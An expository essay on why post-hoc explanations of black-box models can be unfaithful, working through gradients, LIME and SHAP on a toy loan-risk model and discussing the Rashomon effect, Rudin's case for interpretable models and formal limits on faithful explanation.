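# Why post-hoc explanations of opaque models can be unfaithful: instability, local fidelity and the Rashomon effect

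## Black-box models, post-hoc explanations and what it means for one to be faithful

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after the model is trained. People use these explanations when the model is a black box, meaning that they cannot follow its computation because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. One common kind is the feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. Organisations in lending, health care and public services use post-hoc explanations to justify decisions to the people affected and to show that they comply with regulations, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produces its outputs. Because the explanation comes from a separate method, it can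 misdescribe the model, and readers usually cannot tell when it does.

Suppose a bank's neural network estimates a 45% risk of default from twenty numbers in a loan application. The bank refuses the loan and writes to the applicant that this was "because of your income".

That could mean several things, any of which can be true while the others are false. A slightly higher income might have lowered the computed risk. Income might account for most of the gap between this applicant and another applicant whom the bank approved. On a stronger reading, the bank would refuse anyone with this income, whatever else was on the form. Many applicants will also take the letter as a statement about the world, that people on such incomes tend not to repay.

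A US creditor who refuses a loan must state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. But it doesn't require any particular method for choosing them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points to two methods that the interpretation gives as examples. One compares the applicant with the average of those at or just above the passing score, and the other with the average of all applicants. The same applicant can fall furthest short on income in one comparison and on debts in the other, so the two methods can produce different principal reasons.

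### Why the weights do not give a readable rule

A neural network is a chain of simple steps. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (weights), adds them up and, in the most common design, passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A small network for the bank, with twenty inputs, two layers of a hundred units and one output, has 12,301 stored numbers. The image classifier Inception has about 23 million (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*).

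The bank's network is hard to understand partly because of its size, but also because its inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of others. A linear model has a single weight that gives the effect of income for every applicant, but in the network income enters through a hundred weights. None of these gives the effect of income, because the other nineteen inputs help determine which units pass anything on. An extra thousand a year may change the output a lot for an applicant with heavy debts and hardly at all for one without.

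Information is also spread over many units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units and so, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, cannot give each property its own. Mixed units are weak evidence for superposition, though, because they also appear in models with capacity to spare (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Whatever the cause, someone inspecting the units one at a time will not find one that stands for "income too low".

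Unfaithful explanations are hardly a problem for an interpretable model, one whose form is constrained so that people can follow it. A reader of a small decision tree can trace the path from the top to the answer. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." For a complex model, they propose using a simpler model that approximates it, but the approximation can disagree with the original.

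### Three methods on a model small enough to check

The three methods below are easiest to compare on a toy model with two inputs. Let s be the applicant's income shortfall, from 0 (comfortable) to 1 (very low), and t the debt load, from 0 (none) to 1 (heavy). The model's risk of default, in per cent, is

risk = 5 + 5s + 15t + 20st

The last term is an interaction between low income and heavy debts. A person with a comfortable income and no debts has a risk of 5%. Low income alone raises it to 10%, heavy debts alone raise it to 20%, and the two together, as in the refused applicant's case, raise it to 45%.

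The gradient method, the oldest of the three, measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defines the explanation of a yes-or-no classifier's output as the gradient of the predicted probability, the list of its derivatives with respect to each feature. The sign of each derivative gives the direction of the feature's effect, and the size gives its strength. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did the same for images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned that a network's class score, though highly non-linear, is close to linear near any one image, and that the weights of a linear function show which inputs matter. One backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel, and plotting the sizes produces a "saliency map" of the pixels where the smallest change would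 move the score most.

For the toy model, the derivatives are 5 + 20t for income shortfall and 15 + 20s for debts. They are 25 and 35 at the applicant's position, and 5 and 15 at the position of the person with no troubles. The gradient is exact, but it only describes the effect of an arbitrarily small step from one point. If a model outputs only yes or no, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, which is correct but doesn't help the applicant.

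**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The method does not need to see inside the model, only to send it inputs and record the outputs. It begins by redescribing the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It then goes as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by switching off random subsets of the parts.
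2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The fit minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², where f is the black box, g is the linear model, z is an altered copy, z′ is the description of z as a string of ones and zeros, and π(z) is the weight of z. g is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the outputs of a complex one.

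LIME needs an extra step for tabular data, which Garreau and von Luxburg describe in detail. It cuts each column into bins, by default at the quartiles, then draws bins at random and a value inside each. It records a one if the new value is in the applicant's own bin and a zero otherwise. The coefficient for income therefore compares the applicant's income quartile with the other three, and doesn't measure the effect of earning another thousand a year. The width σ is hard to choose, because a very large σ makes one line summarise the whole model, while a very small one gives meaningful weight only to copies in the applicant's own bins, which leaves no variation to fit.

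Suppose we fit a line to the toy model's predictions, with s and t each set to 1 when a feature is at the applicant's level and 0 when it is at the comfortable level. Each switch away from the applicant's level cuts a prediction's weight in the fit to a quarter. The best-fitting line is −7.8 + 21s + 31t. It gives the applicant a default risk of 44.2%, close to the model's 45%, but gives a person with a good income and no debts a risk of −7.8%, compared with the model's 5%. Ribeiro and colleagues asked only that the surrogate match the model near the case being explained, and wrote that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity.

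**SHAP.** The third method borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In Lundberg and Lee's use of it the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. For a model with d features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are "present". The fraction looks forbidding but has a plain reading. Put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and write down how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders.

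Two features can be added in only two orders. An absent feature takes the value it has for the person with a comfortable income and no debts. If income is added first, the risk rises from 5% to 10%, a change of 5 points. If it is added after debts, the risk rises from 20% to 45%, a change of 25 points. The average is 15. For debts the changes are 15 and 35 points, which average 25. These two attributions sum to 40, the gap between the applicant's 45% and the other person's 5%. This illustrates completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on the background data, the reference inputs that supply the values of absent features.

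Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies completeness and three further conditions: interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. Much of SHAP's standing comes from this proof. But the proof assumes v is already defined, and for a predictive model somebody has to choose v, because a network cannot run with an input missing.

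Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features. That is hard to compute, so they approximate it by treating the features as independent. The software takes rows of background data, replaces the known features with the applicant's values, runs the model on each hybrid row and averages the outputs. Some hybrid rows are impossible, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the approximation equals the defined value only when the features are independent. General-purpose versions of SHAP add a second approximation by sampling the subsets of features, because twenty features have over a million subsets.

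The choice of background data can change which reason ranks first. Suppose the applicant is compared with a person who has a comfortable income and equally heavy debts. Because the debts are the same, they get zero, and income gets the entire 25-point difference between 20% and 45%. With one row of each kind in the background data, income gets 20 points and debts get 12.5.

| Method and setting | Income | Debts |
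|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the applicant | 25 | 35 |
| LIME, each switch cuts the weight to a quarter | 21 | 31 |
| SHAP, compared with good income and no debts | 15 | 25 |
| SHAP, compared with good income and heavy debts | 25 | 0 |
| SHAP, both comparisons equally | 20 | 12.5 |

Every row is calculated correctly from the same formula for the same applicant, yet debts are the main reason in three rows and income in two. Sarpong and Commey get the same kind of result from the even simpler model x₁x₂, and say the answers are valid relative to their baselines because they answer different questions. That seems right, but whoever writes the bank's letter then has to say whom the applicant is being compared with, since "because of your income" is neither true nor false without that information.

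### Faithful and merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions than they would without the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Users' approval and improved performance therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. An expert's judgment that the reasons look sensible cannot establish it either, because a model may reach its outputs in a way no expert would think of.

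An explanation can be checked against the model only if it makes a definite claim. For example, a bank's model might refuse anyone with a low income or heavy debts. If an applicant has both, the bank might give income as the reason. One auditor keeps the income figure and resets the debts to zero. The refusal stands, so income is enough to explain it. Another auditor resets the income and keeps the debts. The refusal stands again, so income appears to make no difference. Both tests are common; the first measures sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third based on predicted changes in the score, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that the general demand for faithfulness is incomplete until the explanation's purpose is specified. Once the bank has specified what it is claiming,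 whether the claim is true depends only on the model.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model leaves out some of what the model does, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input where the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, rather than label it faithful or unfaithful.

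### Fidelity, coverage and stability

Several measurable properties are related to faithfulness, and authors often use the terms interchangeably. One is fidelity, the agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the model's over a stated set of inputs. Fidelity depends on the set chosen, since the LIME line above is within a point of the model at the applicant but almost thirteen points off at the untroubled borrower. An average can hide this difference, and *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) warns that a surrogate may be accurate on average over a neighbourhood but wrong in the very part that the user takes the explanation to describe.

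A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still be unfaithful. Suppose that everyone in the test data with a low income lives in one district and everyone else lives elsewhere. A surrogate that uses income will give the same output in every case as a model that uses only the district. The bank's letter would then falsely name income as the reason. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that models with the same outputs reach them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in much of the work in the field.

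Coverage is the share of inputs to which an explanation is meant to apply, and it is clearest for rules. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) proposes rules called anchors, of the form "if these conditions hold, the model gives this output", and scores each by its precision, the proportion of cases meeting the conditions for which the model gives that output. Adding conditions tends to raise precision and always narrows the set of cases. The rule "income under 20,000" might cover a fifth of applicants with many exceptions, while "income under 20,000, debts over 15,000 and less than a year in the job" might cover one in a hundred with almost none. LIME gives no such boundary. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) observe that the region in which a local linear explanation holds is often unstated, so a reader cannot tell whether it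 applies to the next applicant. They also show that an explanation's score depends on which inputs the model receives. For example, an explanation that ignores marsupials may score well for an animal recogniser used in North America and badly for the same recogniser used in Australia.

An explanation is stable if it stays the same under a stated change, which may be rerunning the method, slightly changing the input or retraining the model. For small changes of input, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) measures stability with a local version of Lipschitz continuity. It divides the distance between two explanations by the distance between their inputs and finds the largest ratio among close neighbours. A large ratio means that nearly identical applicants can get very different explanations.

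An explanation can have a large ratio and still be true. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants who earn under 30,000 on their debts alone, and everyone else on their years in the job alone. Two applicants are identical except that one earns 29,900 and the other 30,100. The gradient gives debts as the reason for the first and years in the job for the second. Both explanations are true, and they differ because the model itself treats the two people differently. An explanation can also be stable and false. A program that prints "late payments" in every letter, although the model has no such input, gives the same false reason on every rerun and for every applicant. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) attributes the problem to the usual measure, which is based on the assumption that the model behaves alike on similar inputs. A rerun is a cleaner test, because if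 the reasons change while the model, input and background data stay fixed, the change cannot come from the model.

### The Rashomon set

So far there has been one model. A bank that trains its network again, from different random starting weights, will get another, and the second may be just as accurate. The Rashomon set collects all such models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it for a class of models F, a loss L that measures prediction error, a reference model f₀ and a tolerance ε:

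R(ε) = { f in F : E L(f) ≤ E L(f₀) + ε }

Here E is the average over the population, and f₀ is commonly the best model in the class. If the best loss is 0.20 and ε is 0.01, every model with a loss up to 0.21 is in the set. Some papers, such as *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), make the tolerance relative and admit losses up to (1 + ε) times the best, which is 0.202 with the same numbers. The set also depends on the data, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) stresses that a new sample from the same population can produce a different one.

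The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that fit the same data about equally well but differ in how they reach their outputs. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into statistics in 2001. It comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect as similar predictions with different rankings of the features. For example, one of the bank's networks may refuse the applicant mainly because of income, and the other, equally accurate network mainly because of debts. Explanations that give these reasons conflict with each other, yet each may be perfectly faithful to its own network.

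### Three questions to keep apart

The bank's letter therefore raises three questions, and evidence on one is often no evidence on the others.

Is the explanation true of this model? Only the model can settle that, once the bank has fixed the comparison it has in mind.

A post-hoc explanation may not be reproducible. Hwang and colleagues describe a credit model that turns down a woman they call Alice. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and application ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest instead. An applicant who received only the first list would not know that the second existed.

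An explanation that is faithful to one network may be wrong for another model in the Rashomon set, and even one that holds across the whole set may not identify causes. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which users rarely state and which hold even less often. An applicant who takes a second job and applies again needs the letter to be true of the model and the bank to still be using that model. An economist who wants to know why people default needs evidence about causes beyond what the letter provides.

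## The argument that a simple explanation must misdescribe a complex model

Some critics hold that any post-hoc explanation of a complex model is bound to be unfaithful, whatever method produces it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known version of the argument. Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist who builds interpretable models. By an explanation she means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour, in other words a surrogate. Her argument has four steps:

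1. A surrogate that was completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box.
2. People could then use the surrogate alone, so the original model would have been interpretable all along.
3. The original is in fact a black box, so no surrogate that people can follow is completely faithful to it.
4. Every such surrogate therefore misrepresents the model for some inputs.

She then considers a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, people cannot trust the explanations, and so they cannot trust the black box either.

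Her second objection is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features, as in the example of income and district. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, and do not explicitly use race. But race is correlated with both in the data she has worked with, so a rule based on race can imitate such a model fairly well. An explanation that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then match the model's prediction but give the wrong reason for it. Rudin thinks journalists made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and keep the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model computes.

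### Which models and explanations the argument covers

A model can be unreadable and still have a short, exact description. Suppose the bank trains its network until its outputs match the toy formula for the risk of default. Nobody could find the formula by reading the weights, but it would reproduce every output. Rudin's answer, from her second step, is that the bank should use the formula and discard the network, which is good advice if the bank has found the formula. A secret model can also be an exception, because it may be simple enough for its owner to explain perfectly. Her argument therefore applies to models whose behaviour is too complicated for any short description.

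The argument also applies only to explanations that make a claim about every input. A surrogate does this because it gives an output for any applicant, and each disagreement with the model is an error. A letter to one applicant can claim much less. In the toy example, the bank could write, "With a comfortable income and the same debts, your risk would have been 20% instead of 45%." This sentence is true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model, and the bank can check it by running the model twice.

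An appendix to Rudin's own paper gives another example, a model that refuses a loan if an applicant meets any condition on a list, such as having a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. The list might contain hundreds of conditions, but the bank only has to show the applicant one that she meets, because the model would refuse her whatever else was in her file. A short explanation can therefore leave out much of a long model and still be exactly true.

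Even given such a reason, the applicant might not get the loan by clearing up the delinquency, because she may also meet another condition for refusal. The bank can read the reason directly off this model, which it cannot do with a neural network. To give the same kind of reason for a network, someone would have to show that the network refuses every possible applicant with those two features, and testing a sample of applicants would not be enough.

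An explanation can also leave out so much that it is useless. Rudin shows two essentially identical saliency maps for one image, although one marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute. Even if both maps correctly mark the pixels that matter, they don't help a user understand why the network scores one label higher than the other.

### What 90% agreement shows

Rudin treats the share of inputs on which the surrogate disagrees with the model as the share of explanations that are wrong. These are different quantities, because the bank can run both models on any application and withhold the surrogate's explanation when they disagree. The applicant cannot run this check, so has to rely on the bank to do it.

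Explanations are harder to judge when the two models agree, because the models can give the same output for different reasons. Rudin makes this point about race and criminal history. If a bank refuses 90% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with it 90% of the time without using any feature. The share of wrong explanations may therefore be far higher than the 10% of cases in which the models disagree, and it cannot be calculated from the agreement rate.

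An explanation with a known error rate can still be useful, just as a medical test that is sometimes wrong can be. But doctors know how often a test fails because researchers have compared its results with a more reliable diagnosis. For a black box, there is usually no independent record of the true reasons to compare an explanation with. That justifies Rudin's worry more than the 10% error rate does.

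Her final step, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the model, is weaker. A bank can measure how often its model predicts default correctly without explaining any of the predictions. But if the explanation is bad, the bank loses a way to check whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a data-entry error or a stand-in for race.

### Explanations as idealisations

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas, but it still explains why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside. The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), defends post-hoc explanations on these grounds. He argues that they can work like idealised models, which help people understand a complicated system by leaving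 out or distorting details that matter little for the purpose.

This is a good answer to the claim that any inaccuracy makes an explanation worthless. The LIME line for the refused applicant, −7.8 + 21s + 31t, ignores the interaction between income and debts, but it correctly shows that both raise the risk and that debts matter more at her position. An engineer who wants a rough idea of how the model behaves near her might reasonably prefer the line to the full model.

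But physicists know that the ideal gas law fails mainly at high pressures and low temperatures, and they can estimate the error. The user of a local surrogate often isn't told the region in which it holds, as Dasgupta and colleagues observed. The analogy also doesn't cover Rudin's second objection. The gas law simplifies the effects of temperature and volume, which do affect pressure. A surrogate that gives race as the reason, when the model uses criminal history, introduces a cause that the model doesn't contain.

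Whether an idealisation is acceptable also depends on who uses it. The engineer can accept a line that is a few points off, but an applicant who spends a year paying down debts because of the bank's letter needs the letter to be right about her own case. Fleisher's defence therefore works best when an explanation's range and error are known, and for many post-hoc explanations neither is known.

### A proof about completely faithful explanations

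*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the claim that a complex model has no short, faithful explanation. It proves that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand it.

Suzuki and Wang treat an explanation as a string of characters. It is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate, to any precision, the probability the model gives each output. A file containing the model's code and weights meets this condition, but nobody could understand it. Someone reading non-stop at 238 words a minute gets through about 4 billion bits in a year, and a model with a billion parameters in the usual 16-bit format takes up 16 billion. Because "understandable" is hard to define, they instead require the explanation to be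 short, which it must be for anyone to understand it.

The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to measure how complex a task is. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The conditional version, C(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x as input. The complexity of a task is the average of C(y | x) over its inputs and their correct outputs.

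For any input x, output y and completely faithful explanation e of the model's behaviour on x, they prove that

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, so the first term grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits needed to store a character, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. The sum of the first term, the length of the explanation and a small allowance can fall below the complexity of the answer by at most a fixed amount. The same holds for averages over a whole task.

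The proof builds a program that prints the answer y. A completely faithful explanation supplies the probability of every possible output. A standard coding method then assigns shorter codes to likelier outputs, so the code for y takes about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to print y, and no program that prints y can be shorter than C(y | x). The logarithm of the explanation's length accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

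Suppose the correct output is an image with a complexity of a million bits, and its surprisal under the model is 100,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation must then be about 900,000 bits long. At 7 bits per character, explaining the model on this one input takes nearly 130,000 characters, the length of a novella. An explanation of the model on all inputs cannot be shorter than this by more than a constant.

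The theorem matters for systems that produce long texts or images, but it is almost uninformative about a single loan decision by the bank. An output's complexity cannot exceed its own length by more than a constant, because a program can contain the output. If the output is "approve" or "refuse", C(y | x) is no more than a small constant, and the inequality does not rule out even a very short explanation. Even for text and images, nobody can calculate the complexity of the task in practice. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that these tasks are complex, pointing out that computers generated text poorly until large language models arrived.

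Suzuki and Wang also leave partial explanations to future work. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, as the list of loan conditions shows, so the theorem does not prove that any particular short explanation is wrong. They conclude that people should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Rudin would instead replace the black box with a short, readable model. Her solution works only for tasks on which simple models do well. Where a task is complex in Suzuki and Wang's sense, the theorem rules it out too, because a short, readable model that performed well would be its own completely faithful explanation.

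### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin argues that such tasks are common. When the data are structured and the features are meaningful, she writes, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex methods, such as deep neural networks, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression or short lists of rules. In one of her examples, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them. In another, using data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

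In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead, and it won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on this data.

Rudin designs interpretable models and chose these examples herself, so they cannot establish how often a simple model is good enough. She accepts that some important application might require a black box, though she says she has not come across one. She also accepts that interpretable models take more work. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, and deciding what counts as interpretable takes knowledge of the field. Her team's software found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute, but many organisations lack analysts trained to build such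 models.

The case is weaker for images and sound, where the raw features are pixels or sound samples and the choice of algorithm affects accuracy more. Rudin's example is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues built them from. The comparisons are part of the network's computation, so an explanation that lists them is true. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see that it matched two heads without knowing whether it did so because of their colour, their shape or the background.

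Rudin proposes that the law should forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This seems easier to defend, because the reports would provide evidence about accuracy that her examples cannot.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

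The Rashomon set gives a reason to expect simple models to do well, because if very many models are almost as accurate as the best one, some of them may be simple. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) makes this precise with the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in a class that belong to its Rashomon set.

They begin with an artificial class of 100,000 models, of which 1% are good, and pick 526 at random to stand for the simple models. The chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a per cent. If only 0.1% of the models are good, it takes 5,156 picks to make that chance about as small. If the simple class contains a good model, an analyst can search that class alone and expect a result close to the best in the complex class.

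In practice, simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore prove a second result, which instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it and that models close to each other have similar losses. A large Rashomon set contains many good models that are far apart. Each has a different simple model close to it, which is also good because its loss is similar, so the set contains many simple models.

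The argument depends heavily on the first assumption. Semenova and colleagues cite an approximation result for models that divide the inputs into N regions and give a single answer in each, as a decision tree does. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With the bank's twenty inputs, halving the guaranteed error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many regions. A tree of that size would be no easier to read than the network. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real data may need far fewer regions, but it shows that a class of models that comes close to every complex model may still be too complicated for people to follow. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

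They suggest running several standard learning methods first, as an indirect check on whether an accurate simple model is likely to exist. In their experiments, when the Rashomon set was large, different methods tended to perform similarly and accurate simple models existed. If the methods all score about the same, it is probably worth looking for an interpretable model. If a deep network scores far higher than the others, the search is less promising.

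Noise in the data also favours simple models, according to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex, so a larger share of the simpler models was good. The paper argues that an analyst who suspects any noise can expect simpler models to perform well, even without knowing how much noise there is. Loan repayment seems a good candidate for a simple model, because it depends partly on later illnesses and job losses that application forms don't record.

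Rudin sees the abundance of good models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one they find most interpretable without losing accuracy. But this choice does not remove the Rashomon effect for the applicant, since the reason she receives still depends on which accurate model the bank chose.

### An attempt with language models

Rudin's recommendation is hard to apply to language models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can generate good text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to build part of the explanation into Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They work at Guide Labs, the company that developed it.

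Before a language model chooses a word, it computes a score for each candidate. Steerling-8B has an extra layer just before this step, which splits the model's internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts that it learned in training, and a remainder. The final step only multiplies and adds, so the score of a word y splits exactly:

score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is that of the remainder. If the concept "sports" adds two points to the score of "goal", this describes the calculation itself, without a surrogate. Madsen and colleagues also trained the model on text with missing words, so when they later hide a word to measure how much it mattered, the model receives the kind of input it was trained on.

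The concept layer accounts for about 4% of the parameters at this size, compared with about 89% in a model of 10 million parameters. To measure how the layer affects performance, the team trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found a small, fixed shift in how performance scales, and concluded that the loss in performance does not grow with model size. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the layer from the effect of less training, so the experiments with and without the layer are better evidence of how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable. The team also had to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and use an automated system to label over a trillion tokens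 (words or parts of words) of training text.

Madsen and colleagues' decomposition is exact only for the model's last step. The much larger network below it remains a black box, and they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A user can see that "sports" raised the score of a word, but not how the network identified the text as being about sports. Madsen and colleagues also warn that a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, which would make the label misleadingly incomplete even though the concept's number was correct.

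## Mathematical results on explaining a single prediction

Most people who want an explanation want it for a single prediction, such as a refused loan. A local explanation describes only how the model behaves on that input and similar ones. It can be exactly right for one input and badly wrong for another, and a model with two features is enough to show why.

### How far a tangent reaches

Take the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Each feature has a slope of 1 there, so the tangent, the linear model that matches both the output and the slopes at that point, is

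x₁ + x₂ − 1

At (1.1, 1.1) the tangent gives 1.2 and the model gives 1.21, so a user who checks only close neighbours will be satisfied. At (−1, −1) the tangent gives −3 and the model gives 1. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the error at every input:

x₁x₂ − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)

If only one feature changes, one of the brackets is zero and the tangent is exact at any distance. At (50, 1), for example, both formulas give 50. The error comes from the interaction between the features. The true slope for x₁ equals x₂, so it changes whenever x₂ does, but the tangent's slope for x₁ is 1 everywhere. At (−1, −1) the true slope is −1, so someone who relied on the tangent and raised x₁ to increase the output would decrease it.

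The bank's toy model contains the same kind of term, and its tangent at the refused applicant is off by 20(1 − s)(1 − t). For a person with a comfortable income and no debts, the tangent gives a default risk of −15%, while the model gives 5%. A curve in a single feature also causes errors. For example, the tangent to x² at 1 is 2x − 1, which is off by (x − 1)².

If a model's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the tangent's error is at most β/2 times the squared distance from the point of tangency. For x₁x₂, β is 1, so the error of the tangent at (1, 1) is at most 0.01 at (1.1, 1.1) and at most 4 at (−1, −1), which are the exact errors. Using this bound requires knowing β, which the user of a black box usually doesn't know and can't calculate from the gradient at a single point.

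### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Explanation methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the black box on many altered versions of the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and how they measure the mismatch between the linear model and the black box.

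| Methods | How they alter the input |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Add small random amounts to the features |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Scale all the features down together |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion | Switch some features off completely |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME fits a linear function to the model's outputs on such copies. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its input and baseline values. KernelSHAP is the general-purpose version of SHAP. Occlusion removes one feature at a time.

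The choice matters even when the black box is linear. Suppose the model is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 6). Methods that add a small amount to each feature assign 3 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, which are the model's weights. Methods that set each feature to zero assign them 3 and 6, because removing x₂ lowers the output by 6. The rankings are opposite even though neither method makes an approximation error, because the first measures the effect of an extra unit of each feature and the second measures the effect of removing it.

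Han and colleagues prove what they call a no free lunch theorem for black boxes that are not linear. Every linear model has some input at which its error in approximating the black box is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve. A local explanation is a linear model, so however well it fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least this large. Looking for the best explanation is therefore pointless until someone has chosen the neighbourhood. But the bad neighbourhood need not be near the applicant, so the theorem is no evidence that the explanation is wrong about her.

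The same choice can determine which method performs best on a test. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on national life expectancy data and on applications for home equity loans, and explained 100 predictions from each. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely affect the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

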